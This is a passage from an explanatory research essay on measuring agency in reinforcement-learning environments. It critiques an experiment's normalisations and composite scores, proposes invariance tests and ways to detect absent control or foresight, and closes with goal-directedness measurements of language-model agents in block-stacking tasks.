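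A small experiment from 2026 illustrates nearly all of these problems. *Implementation*, an unsigned page of research notes on the Daily Alignment site, scores four chains, three grids and a batch of randomly generated MDPs. Kapelko presumably wrote it, since other notes on the site share passages with Kapelko's preprint. The page appears to come from Skalse's project at SPAR (2026), a research mentoring programme.

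Nobody has reviewed the notes, and they leave several formulas undefined, including those for the horizon and the composite scores. The diagnoses below are therefore inferences from the numbers in the notes, not Kapelko's own conclusions. Anyone with the code could check most of them.

### The seven hand-made environments

In a chain, the learner typically has two actions, stay or advance. In a grid, it can move in four directions. The variants of each environment differ in their rewards. For example, Chain-Dense gives feedback almost everywhere, while Chain-Terminal gives very little.

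| Environment | Empowerment | Advantage gap | Value variance | Information difference | Horizon (out of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-Goal | 0.7408 | 0.3305 | 0.2709 | 0.8585 | 7 |
| Grid-Cliff | 0.7408 | 0.0992 | 0.3283 | 1.7201 | 6 |
| Grid-Local | 0.7408 | 0.1864 | 0.3200 | 0.7536 | 7 |
| Chain-Dense | 0.5000 | 0.3713 | 0.4258 | 0.7141 | 64 |
| Chain-Progress | 0.5000 | 0.1915 | 0.4164 | 1.0014 | 8 |
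| Chain-Lottery | 0.5000 | 0.2183 | 0.4217 | 0.6097 | 8 |
| Chain-Terminal | 0.5000 | 0.2183 | 0.4217 | 0.6071 | 8 |

The information difference is apparently the gap between two mutual informations, but the notes don't specify which two. Chain-Progress scores slightly more than 1 bit, the most a two-way choice can carry, so the difference can't simply be the information one action gives about the next state.

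Kapelko concludes that grids are structurally more agentic than chains, that reward clarity explains much of the remaining variation, and that agency declines as random MDPs get larger.

### Dividing by the number of actions

Empowerment ignores rewards, so it has only two values in the table, one for each kind of environment. The chains' value is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. Two actions can carry at most 1 bit per step, and four at most 2 bits. The simplest explanation is that the code divides every environment's empowerment by 2 bits, and that the chains have all the control two actions can give.

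Division is an inferred explanation, and others are possible. For example, a chain whose actions slip about 11% of the time would also have half a bit of empowerment without any division. The formula in Kapelko's preprint has no divisor, so if division is the right explanation, the code must have added it.

On this reading, the grids' 0.7408 corresponds to 1.48 bits, compared with 1 bit for the chains, so the grids offer more control in bits. As a share of the most information their actions could carry, the chains offer more, at 100% compared with 74%. The claim that grids are more agentic therefore holds only if control is measured in bits rather than as a share of that maximum.

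Dividing each environment's empowerment by its own log|A| might seem fairer, but it creates a different error. In the start state of the two-step example, empowerment is 1 bit and log₂ 2 is 1, so the normalised score is 1. Now add a copy of each action, so that A′ does exactly what A does and B′ does what B does. The learner can still reach only two states, and its empowerment is still 1 bit, but the score halves:

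$$\frac{\mathfrak{E}}{\log_2|A|}:\qquad \frac{1}{\log_2 2}=1\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\log_2 4}=0.5$$

With eight copies of each action, it would be 0.25. Real environments can have many redundant actions, such as pressing game controller buttons that do nothing in most situations.

Duplicate actions can also raise a score. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the entropy of actions and the entropy of next states differ when several actions cause the same transition. Kapelko's notes report the entropy of a partly random policy, divided by log|A|. A policy that always chooses A scores 0, while one that chooses A and its duplicate A′ equally often scores 0.5, although both have the same effect on the world.

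Baram and colleagues respond by training policies to maximise the entropy of next states instead. For measurement, a researcher can merge actions that have identical transition probabilities and rewards before calculating anything. They can then report the result in bits next to any normalised score. Merging doesn't help with actions that are only nearly identical.

### Stretching values to run from 0 to 1

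The random MDPs have 5 or 10 states, with 50 MDPs for each combination of size and reward distribution. Value variance, which describes how much the optimal value differs between states, fell by about a third when the number of states doubled. Kapelko interprets this as a flatter landscape, in which "islands" of optimal behaviour are harder to find, and concludes that agency decreases.

The notes give both a raw and a normalised variance. The normalised variance is always the raw one divided by 0.25, the largest variance possible for numbers between 0 and 1. This suggests that the code first rescales the values in each MDP so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and the following argument assumes that it does.

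Under this rescaling, the number of states affects the variance by itself. With two states of unequal value, one becomes 0 and the other becomes 1, so the variance is always 0.25. Additional states mostly fall somewhere between the extremes and reduce it. For a null model, suppose the n values are independent draws from a uniform distribution, with no transitions or choices behind them:

1. After rescaling, one value is 0, one is 1, and the other n − 2 behave like independent uniform draws between 0 and 1.
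2. A uniform draw has an expected square of 1/3, so the expected average of the squares is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{n-2}{3}\right)=\frac{n+1}{3n}$$

3. The average of the values has an expectation of 1/2 and a variance of (n − 2)/(12n²), so its expected square is

$$\frac14+\frac{n-2}{12n^2}$$

4. Subtracting this from the result of step 2 gives the expected variance:

$$\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{12n^2}$$

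| Source of the values | 5 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, Bernoulli rewards (0 or 1) | 0.1493 | 0.0994 |
| Random MDPs, Gaussian rewards | 0.1534 | 0.0993 |
| Random MDPs, uniform rewards | 0.1457 | 0.0985 |
| Independent uniform values, rescaled | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Independent Gaussian values, rescaled | about 0.13 | about 0.09 |

Independent Gaussian numbers lose nearly as large a share of their variance as the MDPs do, and uniform numbers lose about a fifth. Most of the reported decline could therefore come from the rescaling. Independent numbers are only a rough null model, because states in an MDP share successors, so their values are not independent. Calculating the variance without rescaling would show how much of the decline remains.

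Rescaling can also erase the difference between control and no control. The optimal values in the two-step example are 2.7 and 3, and in the no-control twin they are 1.175 and 1.5. After rescaling, both pairs become 0 and 1, so the twin gets the maximum score.

This criticism depends on what the column contains. One table in the notes labels it as the variance of the optimal value, and another labels the same numbers as the variance of the difference between the optimal value and the random policy's value. That difference is 0 in both states of the twin, so rescaling it would require dividing by zero. A program has to handle that case separately, and returning 0 would be sensible.

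### Scores stuck at a ceiling

The raw advantage gap fell by about half between 5 and 10 states, but the normalised gap hardly moved.

| Rewards | Raw gap, 5 → 10 states | Normalised gap | Control advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 3.22 → 1.69 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 7.63 → 7.98 |
| Gaussian | 2.68 → 1.36 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 14.26 → 16.99 |
| Uniform | 2.86 → 1.39 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 4.19 → 4.73 |

The code would produce figures like these if it replaced every gap above 1 with 1. The gaps of 1.7 and 3 in the two-step example would then both score 1, and an environment could lose almost half of its gap without its score changing.

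Kapelko could still be right that choices matter less in larger random MDPs. If each action can lead to any state, its expected outcome averages over more states as the MDP grows, which makes the actions more alike. The raw gap would be better evidence for this than the value variance, but the cap hides its decline. The control advantage, presumably the optimal return minus the random policy's return, suggests the opposite because it rises in all three rows. Doubling the number of states halves measured agency, leaves it unchanged or increases it, depending on the column.

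The horizon has a similar problem. It averages 59.00 steps in every group of 5-state MDPs and between 59.00 and 59.14 in the 10-state ones, whatever the rewards. The notes state neither a discount factor nor a tolerance, but 59 is the first whole number of steps for which 0.95 to that power is below 0.05. A discount factor γ of 0.95 and a tolerance ε of 5% would therefore produce it exactly:

$$H_\varepsilon=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln\gamma}\right\rceil=\left\lceil\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\right\rceil=59$$

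If rewards arrive at a steady average rate, the first H steps supply a share 1 − γᴴ of the total return. The horizon, which is the number of steps needed to get within ε (here 5%) of the total, therefore depends only on γ and ε. With the same transitions and rewards, changing γ to 0.99 would raise the horizon to 299 steps, and changing ε to 1% instead would raise it to 90.

The chains support this explanation. Chain-Dense gives feedback almost everywhere, so a learner should have little need to look ahead, yet its horizon is 64, while Chain-Terminal's is only 8. A formula that measures how long rewards keep accumulating would produce this pattern. If the horizon column was computed that way, a high value doesn't indicate a need for foresight.

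### Composite scores

The notes combine several measures into a composite and rank the environments by it. They contain two sets of composite scores and no formula for either. The following weights reproduce all 14 values to within rounding, where E is empowerment, G the advantage gap, V the value variance and I the information difference:

$$C_{\text{four-part}}=0.4E+0.2G+0.2V+0.2\min\left(1,\tfrac{I+1}{2}\right)$$

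$$C_{\text{three-part}}=0.5E+0.25G+0.25V$$

Neither formula includes "reward clarity", the notes' name for a score based on STARC, a measure of the distance between reward functions. Kapelko nevertheless attributes Chain-Dense's lead over Chain-Terminal to clarity. By these formulas, about three-quarters of that lead in the four-part composite comes from the advantage gap and nearly all the rest from the information difference. Kapelko's preprint defines the degree of agency as distance from an ideal agentic reward function, but the composites don't measure that distance either.

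The next table compares the two composites with two recalculations of the four-part version. The first recalculation removes the cap on the information difference. The second divides the chains' empowerment by log 2 instead of log 4, which raises the empowerment score to 1 if the diagnosis above is correct.

| Environment | Four-part | Three-part | Four-part, no cap | Four-part, chains' empowerment at 1 |
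|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-Goal | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Grid-Cliff | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grid-Local | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Chain-Dense | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Chain-Progress | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Chain-Lottery | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Chain-Terminal | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Chain-Progress ranks second among the chains in the four-part composite but last in the three-part one, because its higher rank comes from the information difference. Grid-Cliff and Grid-Local swap places for the same reason. Without the cap, Grid-Cliff would come first overall.

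In both of the notes' composites, every grid outranks every chain. Kapelko correctly attributes this to the dominance of empowerment, but that makes the ranking depend on the divisor. With a divisor that puts the chains' empowerment at 1, every chain outranks every grid. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the four parts counted equally, Chain-Dense would overtake Grid-Local, at 0.539 to 0.531.

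Composites in other fields have the same weakness. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) recalculated a competition's results for 11 teams under many settings of the scoring formula. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.61 with the official ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scale of one term mattered more than the relative weight of the score's two main parts, because larger values give a term more influence, whatever its official weight. In Kapelko's composites, dividing value variance by 0.25 similarly quadruples its influence.

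The choice of components can matter more than their weights. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of language models that averages six benchmarks, some of which measure almost the same thing. When the weights were varied randomly by a moderate amount, the top model changed 19% of the time. Keeping only three benchmarks, chosen for their independence, left five of the original top ten in place.

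Some composites do pass such a check. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that runs AI models through behavioural experiments, recalculated its ranking under three alternative weightings, and the order stayed the same when every session was included. The treatment of missing data had a larger effect. One model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 when the average covered only the sessions where the behaviour was measurable. Missing data could also explain why Kapelko's notes have two composites, since the information difference is unavailable for the random MDPs.

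### The shaping check that passed

Kapelko ran one invariance test, which passed. In a 5-by-5 grid where actions slip 10% of the time, potential shaping left the control advantage at 40.397226 and a measure called one-step recovery at 2.961244, apart from rounding error below 10⁻⁸. This is useful evidence that the code calculates these two measures correctly.

Neither of them is used in either composite. The advantage gap also passes in theory, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Value variance passes only if it is the variance of the difference between the optimal value and the random policy's value. Shaping lowers the optimal value of each state by that state's potential, so the variance of the optimal value alone can be almost any number, including 0.

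Anyone repeating the test should set the potential of every final state to zero, since otherwise a correct measure can fail it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even for potentials that change during training, so the test can use those too.

A measure that passes a shaping test can still have the other problems described here, because duplicating an action, adding a state or changing a weight involves no shaping.

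### Tests for any metric

The most informative tests change an environment without changing the property of interest. The table covers three such changes to the two-step example. The first duplicates every action in both states. The second duplicates only A, and only at the start. The third adds a lamp to the second state that is red or blue at random and affects nothing, which splits that state into two.

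| Measure | Original | Both actions copied | A copied at the start | Second state split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment, start state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, divided by log₂\|A\| | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Return spread, fixed policies | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Advantage gap, start state | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| MEG, optimal policy | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.58 bits | 2 bits |
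| Variance of rescaled optimal values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Only empowerment in bits passes all three tests. The counting shortcut is meant for deterministic environments, but the lamp makes this one random, so the shortcut would give 1.58 bits and fail the last test.

The advantage gap falls to 0 because the best action ties with its copy. Return spread falls when the state splits because half of the fixed policies now choose differently under the two colours, and those that reach the second state get a middling return. MEG rises when only A has a copy because the optimal choice, B, is now one option in three, so a uniform guess predicts it less well. Merging identical actions and states first would remove all these changes.

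The effective horizon can fail the copying test as well, because it uses the number of actions as the base of a logarithm. Suppose a search in a two-action environment only needs to try sequences of one action, with 16 random runs after each. The effective horizon is then 1 + log₂ 16 = 5. If we add a copy of each action and 16 runs per action are still enough, it falls to 1 + log₄ 16 = 3. The environment would look easier, although the search now takes 64 runs instead of 32.

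The test for rewards is to multiply them all by 10 and, separately, by 0.1, and capped scores fail it. If the normalised gap is the raw gap capped at 1, dividing the rewards in the two-step example by 10 lowers its scores from 1 and 1 to 0.17 and 0.3. Multiplying the rewards in Kapelko's grids by 10 would raise Grid-Cliff's gap from 0.10 to 0.99 and put it ahead of Grid-Goal in the four-part composite, if the other parts stayed the same.

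The discount factor γ should be judged differently because it is part of the MDP, so a score may properly depend on it. In the two-step example, waiting for the reward of 3 is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/3. A score may come from the formula itself if it shifts by the same amount in every environment when γ or the tolerance changes, as the horizon of 59 probably would.

Scores can also be checked against known inequalities. One-step recovery is presumably what a policy gains over random play by looking one step ahead, and control advantage is presumably what the optimal policy gains, so the first should never exceed the second. Yet in the 10-state MDPs, average one-step recovery exceeds average control advantage in all three groups, by up to 0.5%. Either the two columns mean something else or one of the calculations contains an error.

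For composites, the remedy is to vary the weights, caps, divisors and components together and report each environment's range of ranks. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) does this for countries, using 47 alternative models that differ in how they fill in missing data, normalise the indicators and combine them. Even the four versions of Kapelko's composite above rank Grid-Goal from first to fifth and Chain-Dense from first to fourth.

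## How can a real absence of agentic structure be recognised?

A low score that remains after checks for sampling and formula errors is evidence that agentic structure is absent, but it doesn't show which part is missing. The learner may have no control, its choices may not affect the return, good choices may not require foresight, or the policy may lack foresight that would improve the return. Each case produces a different pattern across measures, which researchers can confirm by changing actions, environments and goals.

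### Four kinds of absence

The no-control twin provides a case without control, and the two-step example provides one where foresight is rewarded but a greedy policy has none. Two new versions of the two-step example provide the other cases.

In the equal-reward version, action A gives a reward of 0.9 at the start and ends the run, while action B gives 0 and leads to the second state. Both actions there give a reward of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. Every policy therefore has a return of 0.9, even though actions still determine which state comes next.

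In the pay-now version, B gives a reward of 2 at the start instead of 0, and everything else is the same as in the original. The greedy policy now chooses B and then A, as the optimal policy does, for a return of 4.7.

| What is absent | Environment | Empowerment, start state | Return spread | Advantage gap, start state | Greedy shortfall | MEG of the greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
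| Control | No-control twin | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Effect on return | Equal-pay version | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Need for foresight | Pay-now version | 1 bit | 1.51 | 3.7 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Foresight in the policy | Two-step example | 1 bit | 0.97 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.02 bits |

No single column separates all four cases. The greedy shortfall is 0 in three of them, and MEG is close to 0 in three.

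Two of the zeros depend on how the goal or the rewards are specified. In the equal-pay version, MEG is 0 only towards the return, and a policy that always chooses B scores 1 bit towards the goal of reaching the second state. In the pay-now version, the greedy shortfall of 0 concerns the rewards as written, because potential shaping can make greedy choice optimal in any environment.

### Forcing actions

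The most direct test for control is to send the environment actions that the policy did not choose. With a simulator, a researcher can do this as follows:

1. Save the environment in a chosen state.
2. Send it action A, record the next state and the reward, then restore the saved state and repeat many times.
3. Do the same with action B.
4. Compare the two sets of outcomes, for example by their total variation distance:

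$$D=\frac12\sum_{s',r}\left|\,p(s',r\mid A)-p(s',r\mid B)\,\right|$$

D is 0 if the actions have identical effects and 1 if they have no outcome in common. In the start state, it is 1 for the two-step example and 0 for the twin. D also limits how much a choice can matter, since the average of any quantity that depends on the outcome can differ between the actions by at most D times that quantity's range. With a 40% slip rate in the second state, D is 0.2, so expected reward can differ by at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is the actual difference. Empowerment in the same state is 0.03 bits, which doesn't indicate how much expected reward can differ.

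The comparison must include the reward, because the choices in the second state lead to the same ending. The researcher also has to save states that the policy doesn't visit. A policy that always chooses A never reaches the second state, so a test limited to the states it visits would miss the choice there.

Forcing also avoids the problem of the locked action in Ye's experiment, because the researcher supplies the variation that the policy lacks.

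*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* gives two null models. In one, the world keeps changing but the learner has only one action, so empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps. In the other, an external schedule determines the next state. An analyst who mistakes the schedule for the learner's action calculates 1 bit of control where the true value is 0. Forcing the learner to take different actions exposes the mistake, because the outcome doesn't change.

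If the choice of action affects neither the complete next state nor the reward in any state, no sequence of actions can affect anything later. This does not follow when the record leaves out part of the state, so the researcher should then repeat the comparison over several steps. In either case, showing that D is negligible requires an equivalence test.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

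Forcing compares actions with one another. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, a paper at the AAAI conference, instead compare each action with a null action, such as applying no force or pressing no button. The self-caused effect of action a, given observation x, is

$$\delta(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}[X'(a)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[X'(\varnothing)\mid x]$$

where X′ is the next observation and ∅ is the null action. Their method trains one network to predict how the observation will change. Its prediction for the null action estimates the external effect, and subtracting this from its prediction for the real action gives the self-caused effect.

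Wilkins and Stathis tried the method in three environments. In CartPole, it separated the effect of pushing the cart from the effects of gravity and earlier movement. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road, it separated the chicken's movement from the passing cars. In the third environment, a simulated ape turned its view while standing on a rotating platform. When the two rotations went in opposite directions, the view hardly changed, yet the method recovered both effects. The platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next, which made the external effect easier to predict. The main paper presents these results as plots and images without error scores, so they are better evidence that the method can work than that it is accurate.

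The ape example shows that an observation can stay almost the same even though the learner's action had a large effect. A researcher can also miss control in CartPole, where a push immediately changes the cart's speed and how fast the pole rotates, but changes the cart's position and the pole's angle only at a later step. If the researcher recorded only position and angle, they would find no effect after one step. Wilkins and Stathis leave effects over several steps for future work.

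A self-caused effect (δ) of 0 is also weaker evidence than a D of 0, because δ compares only averages. Suppose an action moves a learner one square left or right with equal probability, while the null action leaves it in place. The average position is the same for both actions, so δ is 0, but the two actions never lead to the same square, so D is 1.

The method also needs records of the learner doing nothing, which a deterministic policy may never do. Some environments have no natural null action either. In the two-step example, both actions have consequences, and choosing A as the baseline would set its effect to 0 by definition. Wilkins and Stathis discuss an objection by Corcoll and Vicente (2020) that doing nothing still affects what happens. They answer that such effects belong to the environment. This answer is reasonable for separating a body from its surroundings, but less so for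 measuring effects on returns, because doing nothing can give the lowest return of any choice.

### Matched environments

A measure can be tested on a pair of environments that differ in one feature. If the measure is supposed to detect that feature, its score should change between the two, while measures of other features should stay the same. The two-step example and its pay-now version form such a pair for foresight. Raising B's immediate reward from 0 to 2 lowers the greedy shortfall from 1.7 to 0 and leaves empowerment at 1 bit. Return spread rises from 0.97 to 1.51, so using it to measure the need for foresight would wrongly suggest that the need had increased.

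*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* does this for control with exact calculations in a small ring-shaped world. In one version, how far a move carries the learner depends on an internal phase that alternates between steps, so the order of moves matters. In the other, the phase has no effect on moves. Over one step, median empowerment is 1.05 bits in both versions. Over two steps, it is 1.66 bits when the phase affects moves and 1.12 bits when it doesn't. A researcher who tested only one step would conclude that the phase makes no difference to control.

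The preprint also compares two sequences, right then left and left then right. The total variation distance between their outcomes is 0.672 when the phase matters and 0.096 in the control version, where it doesn't. The preprint describes the control outcomes as equal up to numerical tolerance, but 0.096 is too large for that, so order still had a small effect.

Switching off the phase effect reduced empowerment but did not change the preprint's measures of persistence and stability, as expected if the measures are well separated. Another comparison raised the learner's skill in two stages, with less noise at each, and median two-step empowerment rose from 0.73 to 1.00 and then to 1.34 bits.

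A further experiment in the same world varied noise and the cost of repairs. In settings where no state guaranteed that the learner could stay safe and repaired, the preprint set empowerment to 0 by convention, without calculating it. The reported collapse of control along with viability is therefore partly a result of that convention. The learner's moves might still have changed its position in those settings, which could be tested by forcing it to make different moves.

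### Does the policy adapt?

Forced actions and matched environments can show that foresight would help, but not whether a policy chooses actions for their consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for this, defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues argue that the agents-and-devices method could mistake such a rock for an agent because it examines only what a system actually does.

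Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the change and wants cheese should then go left.

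Further changes distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the mouse gets cheese with a fixed probability wherever it ends up. If it wants only cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice, because its position no longer matters. If it still adapts, it cares about its position for some other reason.

The result depends on which system the researcher tests. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat learned policies likewise. If the experimenter swaps the rewards in the second state of the two-step example, a frozen policy that chooses B and then A gets 0 instead of 2.7. Retraining produces a policy that chooses B twice and gets 2.7 again,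 so the adaptation comes from the training process.

A system's failure to adapt is informative only if the change made another policy better than the current one and the system could find out about the change. Raising A's reward at the start from 1 to 2 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so even a perfect learner would keep choosing B. Raising it to 3 makes A the best choice. Kenton and colleagues illustrate their procedure with worked examples and prove that it identifies decisions and goals correctly, but the proof assumes optimal agents, consistent tie-breaking and experiments that can alter every relevant mechanism. A partly trained policy would not meet the assumption of optimality.

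A yes-or-no result can hide large differences in adaptation. In their post on agency, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts after a change and how much performance it loses. One possible measure is regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. In the swapped example, the frozen policy's regret is 2.7 and the retrained policy's is 0. MacDermott and colleagues also propose recording which changes to the environment and to the goal a system can handle.

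### Every measurement has a reference frame

Testing a frozen policy and testing its training process give opposite results for the same weights. Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable, because each of the four properties they say make up agency requires a prior choice.

An agent must have a boundary. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a neural network, the boundary could include every layer and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. Jiang (2019) found that even the optimal policy can depend on this choice.

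An agent must also be the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves, but the movement starts outside it. To find the source, an analyst has to choose which variables to include in a causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method depends on this choice. If the model of a mouse seeking cheese leaves out the cheese, their procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal.

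The next property is having a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as pursuing 20 degrees. An analyst therefore needs a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to decide which goals are meaningful.

Finally, an agent adapts. A policy that chooses different actions in different states is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change, since the policy always gives the same response to the same state.

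The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a reference frame and a proof to future work. They also call the choices arbitrary, so one could object that a researcher could get any score by choosing a suitable frame. This objection is justified for scores reported without a frame, because the policy that always chooses A in the two-step example scores 0.02 bits if its goal is the return and 1 bit if its goal is the first reward.

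A quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, and anyone can check them. MacDermott and colleagues give an example for agency. When Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only his sprinkler and his grass, though he can still walk around the garden. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* similarly treats the choice of variables and horizon as part of specifying the system, and compares scores only when those choices match.

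The comparison with motion is imperfect because there is no general rule for converting agency scores between descriptions, as there is for converting speeds between frames. Some absences can be established without such a rule. Merging or ignoring variables can never increase the information that actions carry, so if actions carry 0 bits about the complete state, they also carry 0 bits about any coarser description of it. In the no-control twin, control is 0 at every horizon, and MEG is 0 for every goal defined over states and rewards. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coarser variables, timescale or goal.

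A zero result does depend on where researchers draw the boundary. If the boundary included the random-number generator that decides the twin's outcomes, the enlarged system would determine what happens next. This objection is therefore strongest when researchers choose a goal or boundary after seeing the results, and much weaker when the zero holds across a stated range of frames.

### When the environment holds the memory

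The boundary also affects where memory appears to be. Martin and colleagues define an artefact as an observation that guarantees some different, earlier observation. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place, and when she later sees the fold, she knows she has been there. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artefact without losing any information about what comes next.

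In the paper's grid experiments, seeing the shortest path let learners with 16 weights per action outperform learners with 64 that could not see it. By the paper's definition, the environment supplied memory equivalent to up to 48 weights per action. An analyst who examined only the learner's weights would wrongly attribute the performance to the learner alone.

That path worked more like a map than a memory, since the researchers drew it in advance and it showed the way to the goal. A further experiment is closer to memory because the learner left its own trail, which gradually faded. In that experiment, learners with 256 weights per action met the paper's statistical condition for using external memory. The evidence for learners with 400 weights was weaker, at the 0.11 level. This is modest support, but it comes from learners that received no reward for leaving or following a trail.

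External memory can change a goal-directedness score while the learner's internal capacity stays the same. The forgetful driver who wants the second motorway exit can do no better than flip a coin at each exit, and so has a MEG of 0. If passing the first exit switches on a dashboard lamp, the driver can always succeed by staying on the road while the lamp is off and leaving when it is on, which raises the MEG to 2 bits. The driver had the same goal without the lamp, but scored 0 because neither the driver nor the car kept a record of passing the first exit.

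Researchers can test for such dependence by erasing the trail or disconnecting the lamp. If performance collapses, they should report one score for the learner alone and another for the learner with its external memory.

### A decision procedure

These tests work best in order, because each relies on the result of the one before:

1. Write down the boundary, variables, goal and timescale that the score assumes.
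2. Rule out sampling errors and formula errors.
3. Force actions in a range of states and over several horizons. If states and rewards don't change by more than a negligible margin, control is absent.
4. Compare the returns of different policies, including the best one available. If returns don't differ, the choices have no effect on the return.
5. Compare the greedy policy with the optimal one. If the greedy policy does equally well, the rewards as written require no foresight.
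6. Compare the trained policy with the optimal one. If it falls short, change the rewards or transitions, retrain it and see whether it adapts.
7. Repeat the measurement with more detailed variables, another plausible goal and a wider boundary, and report which results change.

Suppose a researcher trains a policy in the two-step example and calculates a MEG of 0.02 bits towards the return. The frame consists of the trained policy, the states and rewards, the discounted return and a run of two decisions. The calculation uses the complete transition table, so it has no sampling error, and the score is not rescaled.

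Forcing A at the start ends the run and forcing B leads to the second state, so D is 1 and the learner has control. The fixed policies have different returns, so choices affect the return. The greedy policy falls short of the optimum, so foresight would increase the return. The trained policy always chooses A and earns a return of 1, so the problem is in the policy or its training.

The learner may never have tried B, so the researcher makes it choose B in half of its training runs. It still ends up preferring A. It might also look ahead but discount the future too heavily. A learner with a discount factor of 0.2 would value the later reward of 3 at 0.6, less than the 1 from A. If that reward were raised to 30, such a learner would value it at 6 and switch to B, but this one still chooses A. The researcher then restores the reward of 3 and raises B's immediate reward from 0 to 2, as in the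 pay-now version. After retraining, the learner switches to B.

The learner therefore adapts to immediate rewards and, over the range tested, ignores later ones. The original policy has a MEG of 1 bit when measured against the first reward alone. Using more detailed variables or a wider boundary doesn't change its choice of A. The score of 0.02 bits reflects a real absence of foresight, although the policy still pursues a goal.

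## Do the same errors affect measurements of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a text description of its situation and writes an action, such as a search or a click. The program carries out the action and returns the result as more text. The state includes the conversation so far and the website or database the model is working on. Researchers rarely have a transition table for such a setting and usually can't calculate the optimal policy, so they need a substitute for comparing the model with the optimum.

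### Goal-directedness relative to ability

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that benchmarks for these agents conflate intelligence with agency. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by replacing the optimum with the best result that the model's own abilities allow:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

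Here R is the return, and R_able is the return the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate R_able by testing the model on parts of the task. Their tasks involve stacking three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with a noisy instrument and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
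| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting divisions |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building given towers |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All of the above |

For information gathering, the prediction works as follows:

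1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors over many runs.
2. Take the blocks from a run of the full task and add a randomly chosen error to each true height.
3. Select the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the true height of their tower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and average the results.

With three blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the tallest pair is 16.25 cm. Suppose two models both build towers that average 15.5 cm. If the first model's towers should average 16 cm given its measuring skill, it isn't using all of its ability, and its goal-directedness is 0.5. If the second model measures so badly that its towers should average only 15.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.

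Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the results for both were consistent with it.

The shortfall often came from taking too few measurements, although the models could take as many as they liked without penalty. A single reading of an 8 cm block has a typical error of 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings halves it. Yet every model took fewer readings per block in the larger tasks than when measuring was its only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking any.

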